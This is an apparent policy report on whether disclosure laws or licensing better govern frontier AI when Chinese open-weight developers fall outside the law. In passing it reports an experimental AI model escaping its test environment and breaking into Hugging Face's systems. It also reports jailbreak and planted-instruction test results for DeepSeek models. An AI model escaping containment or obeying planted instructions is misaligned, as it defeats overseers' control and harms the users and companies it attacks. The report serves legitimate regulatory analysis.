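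A closed foreign model is like a ship that calls regularly at port, because a regulator can test the service repeatedly and order local companies to stop dealing with it if it fails. Open weights cross the border once, and blocking the developer's next model would not affect the one already released. Port inspectors also apply conventions that most flag states have accepted. No comparable international standard sets out what an AI model must not be able to do, so a government that excluded a Chinese model on its own test would face accusations of protectionism.

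The comparison with medicines shows which users would respect an AI licence without much policing. A hospital or bank has lawyers, auditors and insurers, and would probably refuse an unlicensed model for the same reasons that a pharmacist refuses an unapproved drug. A criminal who wants help with hacking is more like a buyer of illegal fentanyl. The drug trade is easier to police in one respect, because a model needs to be downloaded only once, while a drug buyer who runs out must order again, which gives customs another chance to intercept a parcel.

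The securities case is more relevant to what a regulator can demand from a developer than to what happens to the model file. Under the old SEC test, a company's reporting duty depended on who held its shares, so it could continue after the company left the exchange. Legislators could apply the same principle to AI by requiring a developer to report on a model for as long as many Americans use it, even if the developer has stopped selling to them. The SEC could enforce its rule because many of the companies still had American assets or investors to protect. A foreign developer with neither could ignore the duty, just as DeepSeek told the Italian authority that European law did not apply to it.

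## What do disclosure laws obtain from foreign and open-weight developers?

When an Italian regulator questioned DeepSeek, the company had to respond, if only to say that European law did not apply to it. American disclosure laws would rarely require even that, because they apply only above an amount of training compute that no Chinese model is known to have reached. The European Union's threshold is much lower, but most of what outsiders know about Chinese models comes from the developers' own papers and from tests on published weights.

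### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later refinement. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model. It must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers whose corporate group has more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

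New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Such a clause covers models based on their origin rather than their size, but regulators would struggle to apply it to a developer that denies distilling one.

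Illinois has also enacted a frontier-safety law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which explains a federal bill she co-wrote, groups SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as closely related statutes. If SB 315 shares their compute trigger, the same points about foreign developers apply.

SB 53 makes no exception for foreign companies. Chinese developers have so far escaped it only because they have not crossed its threshold. A Chinese start-up that crossed it with revenue below $500 million would have to disclose little. Its transparency report would have to list a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Most open-weight developers already publish nearly all of this on the download page.

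Enforcement would be harder still. California's attorney general would first have to persuade a court that uploading a file to a public website gave the company enough connection with the state, and then collect the fine. Courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, so the money would have to come from assets that American courts can reach. Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York and a cloud business abroad, has much more to lose than DeepSeek.

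A less prominent California law, AB 2013, has a wider scope on paper. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It has no compute threshold and covers generative AI made available to Californians, whether free or paid. DeepSeek and Alibaba therefore fall within its wording, as does a company that substantially modifies someone else's model. But it sets no penalty, so anyone enforcing it would have to rely on general consumer law.

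### The European Union

The EU AI Act is the only law here that plainly covers Chinese open-weight developers now. Under the Commission's guidelines, a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American threshold. Even offering a model as a free download from a public repository can put it on the European market.

Every provider of such a model has four basic duties: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two. Foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the EU, unless their models are free and open-source.

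The exemption has two limits. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, so a research-only licence does not qualify. A model that poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, loses the exemption. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

Under the EU AI Act, a Chinese developer's duties depend partly on how much computation it used to train its model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 was trained with 4 × 10^24 operations. Under a permissive licence, its developer would have to provide only a copyright policy and a training summary. The developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, about the size of the largest known Chinese training run, would have to meet all the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Providers have until August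 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so DeepSeek-R1's developer does not have to meet its duties for that model until then.

The Commission has had market-access powers to enforce these duties since August, but its first list of signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in August 2025, included no Chinese company. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) records that Mistral committed to the code, which is a voluntary way to show compliance. Meta refused. Companies can comply without signing, so a missing signature does not prove a breach.

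Chinese developers' responses to European authorities have varied with the request. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to meet EU rules on sending personal data to China or withdraw its app from Germany. DeepSeek did neither, and the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google. DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which was investigating whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. It offered to make the warnings more prominent, and the authority closed the case around the start of 2026. Changing the warnings required little of DeepSeek, whereas the data protection authorities wanted it to change how it handled data. Both cases concerned the chatbot, and neither authority obtained any information about the weights that other companies were running.

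### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a federal disclosure bill, H.R. 9925. It came from a 269-page draft that the two circulated in June and later split into 11 bills, according to Saxena. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a model above 10^26 operations. It does not require the entity to be established in the United States, so a Beijing company whose model Americans download would arguably qualify.

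The government would not license models, but developers' duties would increase with size. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, counting affiliates, must also publish a risk framework, register, and pay for a yearly independent audit. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a company must retain an "independent verification organization", a government-licensed outside assessor with access to the company's unredacted records at any time.

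With affiliates counted, Alibaba and Tencent would easily pass both revenue tests if they trained a large enough model, though not necessarily the spending tests. Independent start-ups might stay at the lowest level. The outside assessment would pose a further problem for a Chinese company, because Beijing's draft export controls would require a licence to send unpublished weights, source code or architecture designs abroad. Giving an American assessor access to those materials would probably count as sending them abroad. Without a licence, the company could then be unable to comply with both American and Chinese law.

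The bill also makes it difficult to cover smaller models later. The Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but cannot lower them. The Under Secretary must consider algorithmic efficiency, yet rising efficiency is mostly a reason to lower a compute threshold. If the best Chinese models became much more capable but stayed at 2 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

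The duty to report critical safety incidents fits open weights poorly. These incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception of the developer by the model. Once the weights are public, nobody can steal them, and the developer can't see what happens on other people's machines, so it would mostly learn of incidents from the news. However, releasing weights can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new transparency report. If Meta offered a model as a closed service and later published its weights, it could not rely on the earlier report.

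The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". An American developer therefore couldn't use the marginal-risk argument to excuse a dangerous answer merely because a Chinese downloadable model gives the same one. But another part of the definition covers help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", and the developer could argue that an open-weight model makes it available. Courts or regulators would have to reconcile the two phrases.

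The bill is mainly a disclosure law, but it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Trahan's office says this would be the only federal way to restrict a model on those grounds. Lutnick's June letter cited a different ground, diversion to foreign military intelligence, so a similar letter might still be possible.

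On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline without full bill text. The July version would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The new outline would preserve state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that it would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

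The change to preemption could matter most for foreign developers. The revised version would let a state set its own threshold at 10^25 and require reports from the largest Chinese developers, which the July version probably would not allow.

Another House bill does not rely on compute alone. LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* summarises the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026, which would cover a model that meets any one of four conditions: a potentially dangerous level of performance, more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, or more than 10^26 operations. The download condition could reach a Chinese open-weight developer that has no American customers. Download counts are imperfect because automated systems can download the same file repeatedly, and a developer's total falls if users prefer derivatives uploaded by others. Still, a large download count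 is public, whereas training compute often is not.

| Law or bill | What triggers it | A Chinese developer that publishes weights and sells little locally | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Below the threshold so far | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Below the threshold so far | State attorney general |
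| EU AI Act | About 10^23 operations; more duties from 10^25 | Covered, with a partial exemption below 10^25 | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 10^26 operations; more duties by revenue and spending | Below the threshold so far | US attorney general and participating states |
| H.R. 8094 | Any of four triggers, including downloads | Possibly covered through downloads | Federal Trade Commission |

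### What developers publish anyway

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies a point for each of 100 items of information they adequately disclose, such as the sources of their training data, the compute they used and how they monitor misuse. The December 2025 edition included DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. The average score across 13 companies was about 41, down from 58 the year before.

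The nine American companies averaged 43, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 29, and Mistral, the only European company, scored 18. Without IBM, which scored 95, and Writer, a supplier of business software that scored 72, the American average falls to 31, almost the same as the Chinese average. Nationality therefore explains little of the difference among companies that compete directly. IBM and Writer sell mainly to corporate customers, who may insist on knowing where a model's data came from.

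The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, also from December 2025, shows a wider gap. A panel of experts grades companies on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, and its grades involve more judgement than a count of disclosures does.

| Developer | Transparency score, out of 100 | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|
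| IBM (US) | 95 | Not graded |
| Anthropic (US) | 46 | C+ |
| Google (US) | 41 | C |
| OpenAI (US) | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek (China) | 32 | D |
| Meta (US) | 31 | D |
| Alibaba (China) | 26 | D− |
| Mistral (France) | 18 | Not graded |
| xAI (US) | 14 | D |
| Zhipu (China) | Not scored | D |

The leading three American developers are well ahead on safety, but Meta and xAI get the same grade as DeepSeek and Zhipu. DeepSeek and Zhipu both received an F in the summer edition, so their practices, or what they told the public about them, had improved somewhat. Both indexes appeared before SB 53 took effect, so they show what companies disclosed when American law required little.

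DeepSeek's disclosure is uneven in ways its scores don't show. The company has explained its model designs and training methods in more detail than most American competitors have. Its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, put the cost of the reinforcement learning that turned an existing base model into R1 at about $294,000 and included safety results that its first paper had lacked. The company said much less about its training data. Developers earn scientific credit for publishing ingenious methods, but not for disclosing their use of copyrighted books or how customers misuse their products.

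Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, found the same unevenness in Europe and America. Mistral had published only a framework for moderating users' inputs, with no testing of dangerous abilities. Meta had a safety framework but released Llama 4 without a public assessment against it, and the framework did not commit the company to publish one. They also point out that nobody can verify whether companies follow their published frameworks.

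Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in the spring of 2025 and judged that it might give significant help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which came out the same spring and which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks that July, but DeepSeek had published no comparable judgement. R1 may still have been less dangerous, because general benchmarks do not measure help with weapons.

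### Testing a model without the developer's help

Anyone with enough hardware can test published weights, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it measured how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability. Such tests can answer questions that a developer would prefer not to address. In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's models on its own machines. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from the user's task.

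CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and its report emphasized the danger of adopting Chinese models. But DeepSeek cannot revoke access to the weights, so a university in Singapore or Zurich could repeat the test and publish a different result. Outsiders can rarely check a closed model as freely, because the developer decides who gets an account and can change the model between tests.

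Congress has considered making this testing a permanent government function. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have established CAISI by law, under a director who would oversee evaluations of AI systems in the United States and of "competitors". Such testing can obtain information about foreign models without the consent of foreign companies.

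Testing leaves three large gaps. Testers can start only when the weights are public, and by then the release is irreversible. They cannot see the developer's unreleased models, its security against theft or its incident records. They may also miss a dangerous ability that the model has.

Outsiders also can't tell from the weights how much compute went into training, although American law depends on that number. Anyone can find the number of active parameters in a published model, but only the developer knows how many tokens it used in training. For example, outsiders can guess that Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 model stayed below 10^26 operations, but they can't prove it. A foreign developer just above an American threshold could stay silent, and the attorney general would have to build a case on estimates.

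### Products that do not name their base model

Test results help customers only if they know which model they are using. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, a large model specialised in Japanese and developed under a government support programme. Its announcement credited the open-source community in general terms, but users found that the published configuration file named the architecture of DeepSeek V3. Anyone relying on the announcement would have had no reason to look up CAISI's findings on DeepSeek.

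The discovery was easy because Rakuten had published its weights. Closed products contain fewer clues to their origin. In the same month, the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor acknowledged this after a developer noticed a model identifier that revealed the origin. A Cursor employee said that the base accounted for about a quarter of the compute used for the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. The company conceded that it should have named Kimi from the start.

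American frontier laws would not have required Cursor to disclose that it built on Kimi K2.5. Even if Kimi K2.5 had taken as much compute as the largest known Chinese run, 2 × 10^25 operations, Cursor's finished model would have reached only 8 × 10^25, below the laws' threshold. AB 2013 requires a summary of the training data, but a company could arguably satisfy it without naming the model it started from.

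European rules are stricter in this case. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. On its employee's figures, Cursor used three times the original's compute, so it would have a provider's duties for the modified model if it placed that model on the EU market. Most products built on Chinese models probably involve only light fine-tuning, which stays below that threshold. Their makers may still have to keep the original developer's copyright notice, because permissive software licences usually require it. In those cases, the Chinese developer's licence terms do more to reveal a product's origin than the disclosure laws do.

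## Does disclosure lose less than permission when some developers are outside the law?

A disclosure law and a licence with the same threshold miss the same developers, but the gap may not damage both equally. An instrument degrades gracefully if it keeps most of its benefit when some developers fall outside it. Let c be coverage, the share of relevant developers that the law reaches, and B(c) the harm that the instrument averts at that coverage. The share of its full benefit that it keeps is

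B(c) / B(1)

Many people who prefer disclosure to licensing suppose that a disclosure rule covering four developers in five still does about four fifths of the good it would do if it covered all five. They also suppose that a licence becomes useless as soon as one capable developer escapes it.

### What critics of licensing have argued

Few writers have made this comparison directly, but Kapoor and Narayanan come close. Their June 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argues that malicious developers can ignore a licence requirement, and that governments would need extraordinary powers to enforce it unless every capable developer complied voluntarily. Sixteen days later, on their blog AI Snake Oil, they argued that generative AI companies must publish transparency reports because people were debating AI's harms without data. That reason would justify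 disclosure even if every developer obeyed a licence. They also thought a licence might gain "a few years of time" at most, because training costs keep falling. That estimate now looks generous, since the measured lags are only four to eight months.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, compare disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing on whether each is technically feasible and whether an agency could run it. They find disclosure the simplest to set up, because an agency can require companies to publish relevant information without first deciding what counts as safe. A licensing authority has to define safety in advance for models with no fixed purpose, and then decide which updates need a new licence. According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a shorter version of the article, these preparations would probably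 take months, if not years. Reviews can also be slow. The FDA's median review time for a standard drug application was 10.1 months in 2018, longer than any of the usual estimates of the lag.

Guha and colleagues call AI licensing "particularly susceptible to evasion", above all by developers outside the United States, and doubt that similar licences in allied countries would solve the problem. But they expect companies to evade registration too. Nvidia designed slower chips to stay below an American export threshold, and a developer could tune a model to fail the test that triggers a duty. Both tactics would work equally well against a disclosure law, so the article gives stronger evidence that disclosure is easier to run than that fewer developers would escape it.

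The table lists their main concerns. The last column, added for this report, shows what changes when one capable developer stays outside the law.

| Instrument | What a developer must do | Main difficulty | Effect of one developer outside the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish information | Someone has to check the information and be able to act on it | That developer's information is missing |
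| Registration | File information with the government | Thresholds may not track risk, and filings may overwhelm the agency | The register has a gap |
| Licensing | Wait for permission | The agency needs standards before it knows how people will use the model | Refusing other developers may become pointless |
| Auditing | Let an independent party inspect | Auditors need agreed criteria and independence, and the work is expensive | Nobody inspects that developer, but other audits keep their value |

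### Weakest links

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it, including people who did not contribute. They usually assume that contributions add up, so that one person's failure to contribute reduces the total only by that person's share. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under a best-shot rule, the community gets the largest single contribution. Under a weakest-link rule it gets the smallest, which Hirshleifer (1985) wrote in a later correction as

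X = min xᵢ

Here xᵢ is what member i contributes and X is what everyone receives. Suppose several landowners each maintain a stretch of the same sea wall. The lowest stretch determines whether the sea comes in, so raising the others does not help.

Keeping a dangerous capability off the internet is a weakest-link good, because once one developer publishes the weights, other developers' caution no longer keeps the capability from anyone. The two-country formula given earlier has the same form, since the public gets the capability on the earliest release date.

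Hirshleifer found that people tend to underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods. He used the idea to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, since everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. The finding is encouraging for governments that want to cooperate, because none can rely on the others to make up for its own neglect. But it applies to people who all want the good, and a developer that wins customers by publishing its weights may not want containment at all.

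Some information, by contrast, is useful even if only one developer reports it. If one competent developer reports that models can now build browser exploits without human help, software makers everywhere can learn of it, and a second report adds little. Such a warning is close to a best-shot good, which Hirshleifer expected people to underprovide more severely than ordinary public goods. Each company can leave the expense and embarrassment of a warning to someone else, so there is a case for a legal duty to warn.

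### Five developers, four of them covered

The following model is this report's own, and its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. It measures an instrument's benefit as the share of a given harm that the instrument permanently prevents, so a licence that only delays the harm has no benefit in this model.

The model separates misuse from accidents. In misuse, someone uses a downloadable capability to hurt others, and one uncontrolled source is enough to make that possible. Accidents arise inside individual developers, such as when a company loses control of its own system. In July 2026, for example, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, which relied on preliminary accounts, notes that OpenAI is American and mostly keeps its models closed. A law that made OpenAI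 contain its agents would prevent such accidents at OpenAI even if no other company did the same.

At first, suppose that a licence works perfectly on every developer it covers. The benefits are then:

- permission against misuse: 1 if c = 1, and 0 if c is lower
- permission against accidents: c
- disclosure against either: d × c

Disclosure prevents a share d of the harm from the developers it covers, perhaps because customers choose safer products or companies take more care when they must report their failures. If the law covers four of five equally risky developers, coverage is 0.8. If d is 0.2, disclosure prevents 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the total harm.

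| | All five covered | Four covered | Share of benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission against misuse | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Permission against accidents | 1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Disclosure against either | 0.2 | 0.16 | 80% |

Disclosure loses less than permission against misuse, where it keeps most of a small benefit and permission keeps none. Against accidents it does not lose a smaller share, because both keep 80% of their benefit, and permission still prevents five times as much harm. Disclosure's absolute loss is smaller, 0.04 against 0.2, only because its original benefit was smaller.

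The assumption of a perfect licence matters. Let p be the share of accidents that a licence prevents at a covered developer. Permission then prevents a share p × c of accidents and disclosure prevents d × c, so coverage cancels out of the comparison. A legislator who cares only about accidents should choose whichever instrument prevents more of them at the firms it covers, however many firms it misses.

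For a mixture of harms, let a be the share of total harm that comes from misuse. With incomplete coverage, permission comes out ahead if

p × (1 − a) > d

If a licence is perfect and d is 0.2, permission is better unless misuse makes up more than 80% of the harm. If the licence prevents only half of accidents, disclosure is better once misuse exceeds 60% of the harm. Legislators who agree about leakage can still disagree about licensing because one worries mainly about misuse by criminals and the other about accidents in laboratories.

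A licence also has to apply at the right stage. OpenAI's experimental model was under evaluation when it broke out, so a licence required only for release would not yet have applied. A training licence might have helped if its conditions covered how the company contained its agents. For accidents before release, p is close to zero under a release licence.

### What if one developer is nearly certain to cause the harm?

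Real harms fall between the two extremes. Suppose each unregulated developer has a chance q of causing some catastrophe, independently of the others. With n such developers, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A perfect licence on four of the five developers leaves one source of danger. Suppose a disclosure duty on the same four cuts each one's chance of causing harm by a fifth. The table shows how much of the total risk each measure removes.

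| Chance per developer (q) | Risk with no rule | Risk with a licence | Removed by the licence | Removed by disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 1% | 80% | 16% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 50% | 48% | 3% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 90% | 10% | Under 0.1% |

In the first row the developers' risks nearly add up, as in the model's accident case. In the last row one careless developer is almost enough to cause the harm alone, which is close to the model's misuse case. Both the licence and disclosure lose most of their value there. If a reporting duty works only by making covered developers more careful, it cannot help much when a careless developer outside the law is enough to cause the harm.

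Disclosure can therefore keep its value against misuse only if it also helps potential victims protect themselves. A bank that strengthens its defences after a warning is better protected against the misuse of any model, whoever published it. Much of the case for disclosure under leakage depends on whether warnings arrive in time and whether anyone can act on them.

### Do warnings reach defenders in time?

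After a covered developer reports a new capability, a defender is safe only if it can prepare by the time an open-weight equivalent arrives. If the equivalent arrives four to eight months later, a browser maker that can write and distribute a fix within weeks has plenty of time, but a hospital that needs two years to replace vulnerable equipment does not.

The best example of such a head start is Mythos Preview, which selected defenders had about four months before Zhipu launched GLM-5.3. They found flaws by using the model, and a report about it would not have given them the same list. The case is therefore stronger evidence for giving defenders early access than for a disclosure duty. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) similarly argues that defenders need access to leading AI because attackers may be able to use open-weight models whatever a government decides. During the attack on Hugging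 Face, commercial services refused to help with the forensic work, and the company used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines instead.

Warnings give defenders no head start if the covered developer publishes its weights at the same time. Under a law like SB 53, whose transparency report is due at release, attackers could download the weights on the day defenders first read about the danger. Legislators could fix this by requiring the report some weeks before the weights go online, which would delay the release a little but would not require anyone's approval.

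The value of disclosure also depends heavily on whether the law covers the leading developer. If one good warning is enough, a law that covers only the leader provides nearly all the warning that a universal law would, and the benefit against misuse is closer to d than to d × c. If the leader is outside the law, the covered firms describe dangers that are already in circulation. American closed developers currently lead, so American law is well placed to get the earliest warnings. Most other countries have no leading developer and would need a law that reaches foreign companies, as the EU's does.

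Outsiders' tests of open weights come too late to give defenders a head start. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that such tests help only if enough people have the skills and coordination to act on the results. It also says that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when people upload modified versions. A safety warning could easily get lost the same way.

The model's figure of zero for a licence against misuse may be slightly too low, because most people must rent servers to run the largest open-weight models. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, and the cloud companies that supply them can check customers' identities, keep records and limit use.

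### Warnings can help the wrong people

Disclosure can help rivals catch up sooner, which shortens the lag it depends on. Rivals already learn from an announcement that a method works, as with o1, and they would learn more if a law required technical detail. Guha and colleagues raise this worry about American competitiveness, and note that companies already use freedom-of-information requests, which Congress created for the public, to learn about rivals.

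Attackers can also learn from disclosures. A detailed report of a dangerous ability might show them where to look, much as published security fixes let GLM-5.3 build exploits for Firefox.

A legislature can reduce both problems by having developers report confidentially to an agency, which would then warn the organisations at risk. But customers would no longer see the information, and foreign defenders would depend on the agency choosing to warn them. SB 53's basic transparency report requires so little information that it is hardly any use to a rival developer or a power company.

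### When does disclosed information change anything?

The figure of 0.2 for d was arbitrary, and the true value could be zero. Guha and colleagues conclude from earlier research that disclosure works best when people can understand the information, act on it and check it. Securities law meets these conditions unusually well. Analysts interpret complicated accounts for investors, investors can sell their shares, and shareholders can sue a company that lies to them.

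American food labels do worse on the last condition. The government largely stopped testing random samples, and by 1994 its auditors had concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend mostly on the food industry. Disclosure can also backfire. In several experiments, advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest then gave more biased advice, and their clients felt awkward about rejecting it.

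Evidence from accounting and finance suggests that enforcement often matters. One study found that mandatory international accounting standards brought benefits mainly in places that also increased enforcement. But another found that hedge funds, whose clients are mostly sophisticated investors, changed their internal governance in response to disclosure rules even without enforcement. Commercial customers of AI companies may resemble these investors, since they can ask hard questions and move to a competitor. People who download a free model have less influence, because the developer loses no money if they stop using it.

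If d depends on enforcement, it will be lower for a foreign developer that ignores its reporting duty. The model's figure of 0.16 is based on the assumption that the four covered companies file honest reports. A law might formally cover DeepSeek but obtain nothing useful from it, so legislators estimating coverage should count only the developers that report.

A government's authority over an organisation doesn't guarantee good reports either. A 2020 executive order required American federal agencies to publish lists of the AI they used. At best, half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI published one. Customs and Border Protection at first left out a facial recognition system that it used heavily.

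For accidents, someone also has to see inside the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) therefore recommended policies that gather evidence about models that companies use internally, under the principle "trust but verify". An incident report can help other companies avoid a similar accident, but it comes after something has gone wrong. Without an auditor or whistleblower, people outside the company may not know that a report is missing.

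### What does a failed licence leave behind?

A licence application produces information, so the earlier model was too harsh in giving a licence no lasting benefit against misuse if one developer stayed outside it. Many existing licences require applicants to disclose information, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework for AI would have required tests before release and incident reports afterwards. Suppose an authority tests an American model in January and finds that it can attack power stations. If a Chinese company publishes an equivalent in June, refusing the American application no longer keeps the capability from the public, but the authority has had five months to warn power companies.

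An approval requirement may even produce better information than a disclosure duty. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug companies run more tests than they otherwise would, and follow the regulator's methods, because the regulator can refuse approval. Companies also want the regulator to trust them because they will have other products to submit. Their evidence on what happens after approval supports this. Of 85 studies that companies had committed to carry out after the FDA approved their drugs in 2008, they had completed 26 five years later, and eight more were under agency review. Some of the remaining studies may have needed more time, but companies had less reason to hurry once their drugs were on sale.

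*Certified Safe* (2024), which urges governments to consider approval rules for the most advanced AI, counts reducing companies' information advantage among the benefits of such rules. It adds that only the most expensive models would need regulating, so there would be few applications. Regulating only those models may be enough to address accidents at the leading companies, but as training becomes more efficient, cheaper models can acquire the abilities that criminals want.

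To add the value of this information to the model, let i be the share of misuse that an authority averts by passing on what it learns from applications. With incomplete coverage, permission's benefit against misuse is then i × c instead of zero, and disclosure is better only if d is greater than i. Neither Guha and colleagues nor Carpenter and Ezell make this argument, but it follows from their accounts of how applications produce evidence.

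Two things could make i smaller than d. A licensing authority may keep its findings secret. After the GPT-5.6 review in June, for example, the public learned more about whether Washington had approved the model than about what its testers had found. Applicants also have a strong reason to make a dangerous ability look weak, because a bad result can keep their product off the market. Under a disclosure duty, they risk embarrassment and lost customers, which they may fear less. Regulators can reduce the first problem by publishing a summary once it is safe, and the second by running their own tests. A licence combined with those duties would provide most of the information that disclosure does. Disclosure's main advantages would then be lower cost and more developers staying within the law.

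### Do lighter duties keep more developers inside the law?

In the model so far, both instruments cover the same four developers. But a licence burdens companies more than a report does, so it may drive more of them away. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions push users as well as companies towards foreign providers and informal channels, where officials can see less. Its evidence includes a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. It also cites a smuggling network that shipped at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips.

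These figures show that people evade bans when they want something badly enough, but not how many developers would leave because of a licence or how many of those would have stayed under a disclosure law. The departures from American stock exchanges suggest that disclosure also drives some companies away, though mainly those with little to gain by staying. *The Open Weight Paradox* favours controls built into chips, rather than disclosure, as the remedy. It also predicts that fewer people will turn to unregulated services if governments restrict access but offer a supervised alternative at a subsidised price.

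Disclosure might prevent less harm from accidents than a licence, even if the licence drives away many more developers. Suppose a licence drives away three of the four covered developers and a disclosure duty drives away none. A perfect licence on the remaining developer prevents 0.2 of the harm, while disclosure at all four prevents 0.16. A licence that prevents only half of accidents would prevent 0.1 with one developer left and 0.2 with two, so it would need to keep at least two to do better than disclosure. A licensing authority should therefore worry more about losing developers if it doubts its own effectiveness.

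Another possible advantage of disclosure is that legislators can require it of someone other than the developer. Guha and colleagues recommend adverse event reporting, similar to the FDA's system for collecting reports of harm from medicines. An American hospital that uses a Chinese model is subject to American law even if the developer is not, and so is a cloud company that runs the model for others. If they had to report serious failures, officials would learn about foreign models without the developers' cooperation. A government could also license these users, but it would have to review thousands of organisations, most of which pose little risk.

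Such reports would be useful only if the agency could tell which model had failed. Guha and colleagues therefore suggest a register that gives each system a consistent name. Cursor's customers did not know at first that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, so they would have reported failures in Kimi under Cursor's name.

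## Is a licence that only delays diffusion worth its cost?

Based on the lags measured so far, a national licence can delay public access to a capability by perhaps four to eight months. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how defenders use the time and what everyone else loses by waiting.

### The case for buying time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to reduce harm from AI. Governments and companies can influence which capabilities exist and who gets them, for instance through licences or by training models to refuse requests. They can also assume that a capability will spread and prepare society for it, which the paper calls adaptation. To protect a power grid from hackers, for example, a government could deter attacks through agreements that help police pursue hackers abroad, block attacks by patching the grid's software,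 and limit the damage from successful attacks by giving hospitals backup power.

Bernardi and colleagues expect a law aimed at a fixed level of AI ability to become less effective as training gets cheaper, because it would have to cover ever smaller developers, and one day perhaps individuals. They recommend releasing the most advanced models in stages to give society more time to adapt.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". If F is the date when a dangerous ability becomes clearly foreseeable and W the date when it becomes widely available, the buffer is

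W − F

A licence can lengthen the buffer, the time available to prepare for a dangerous capability, only by delaying the capability's spread. Better testing and forecasting lengthen it by giving earlier warning, and they need no control over foreign developers. Toner thought the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had already begun, because developers had seen the ability coming in their own tests.

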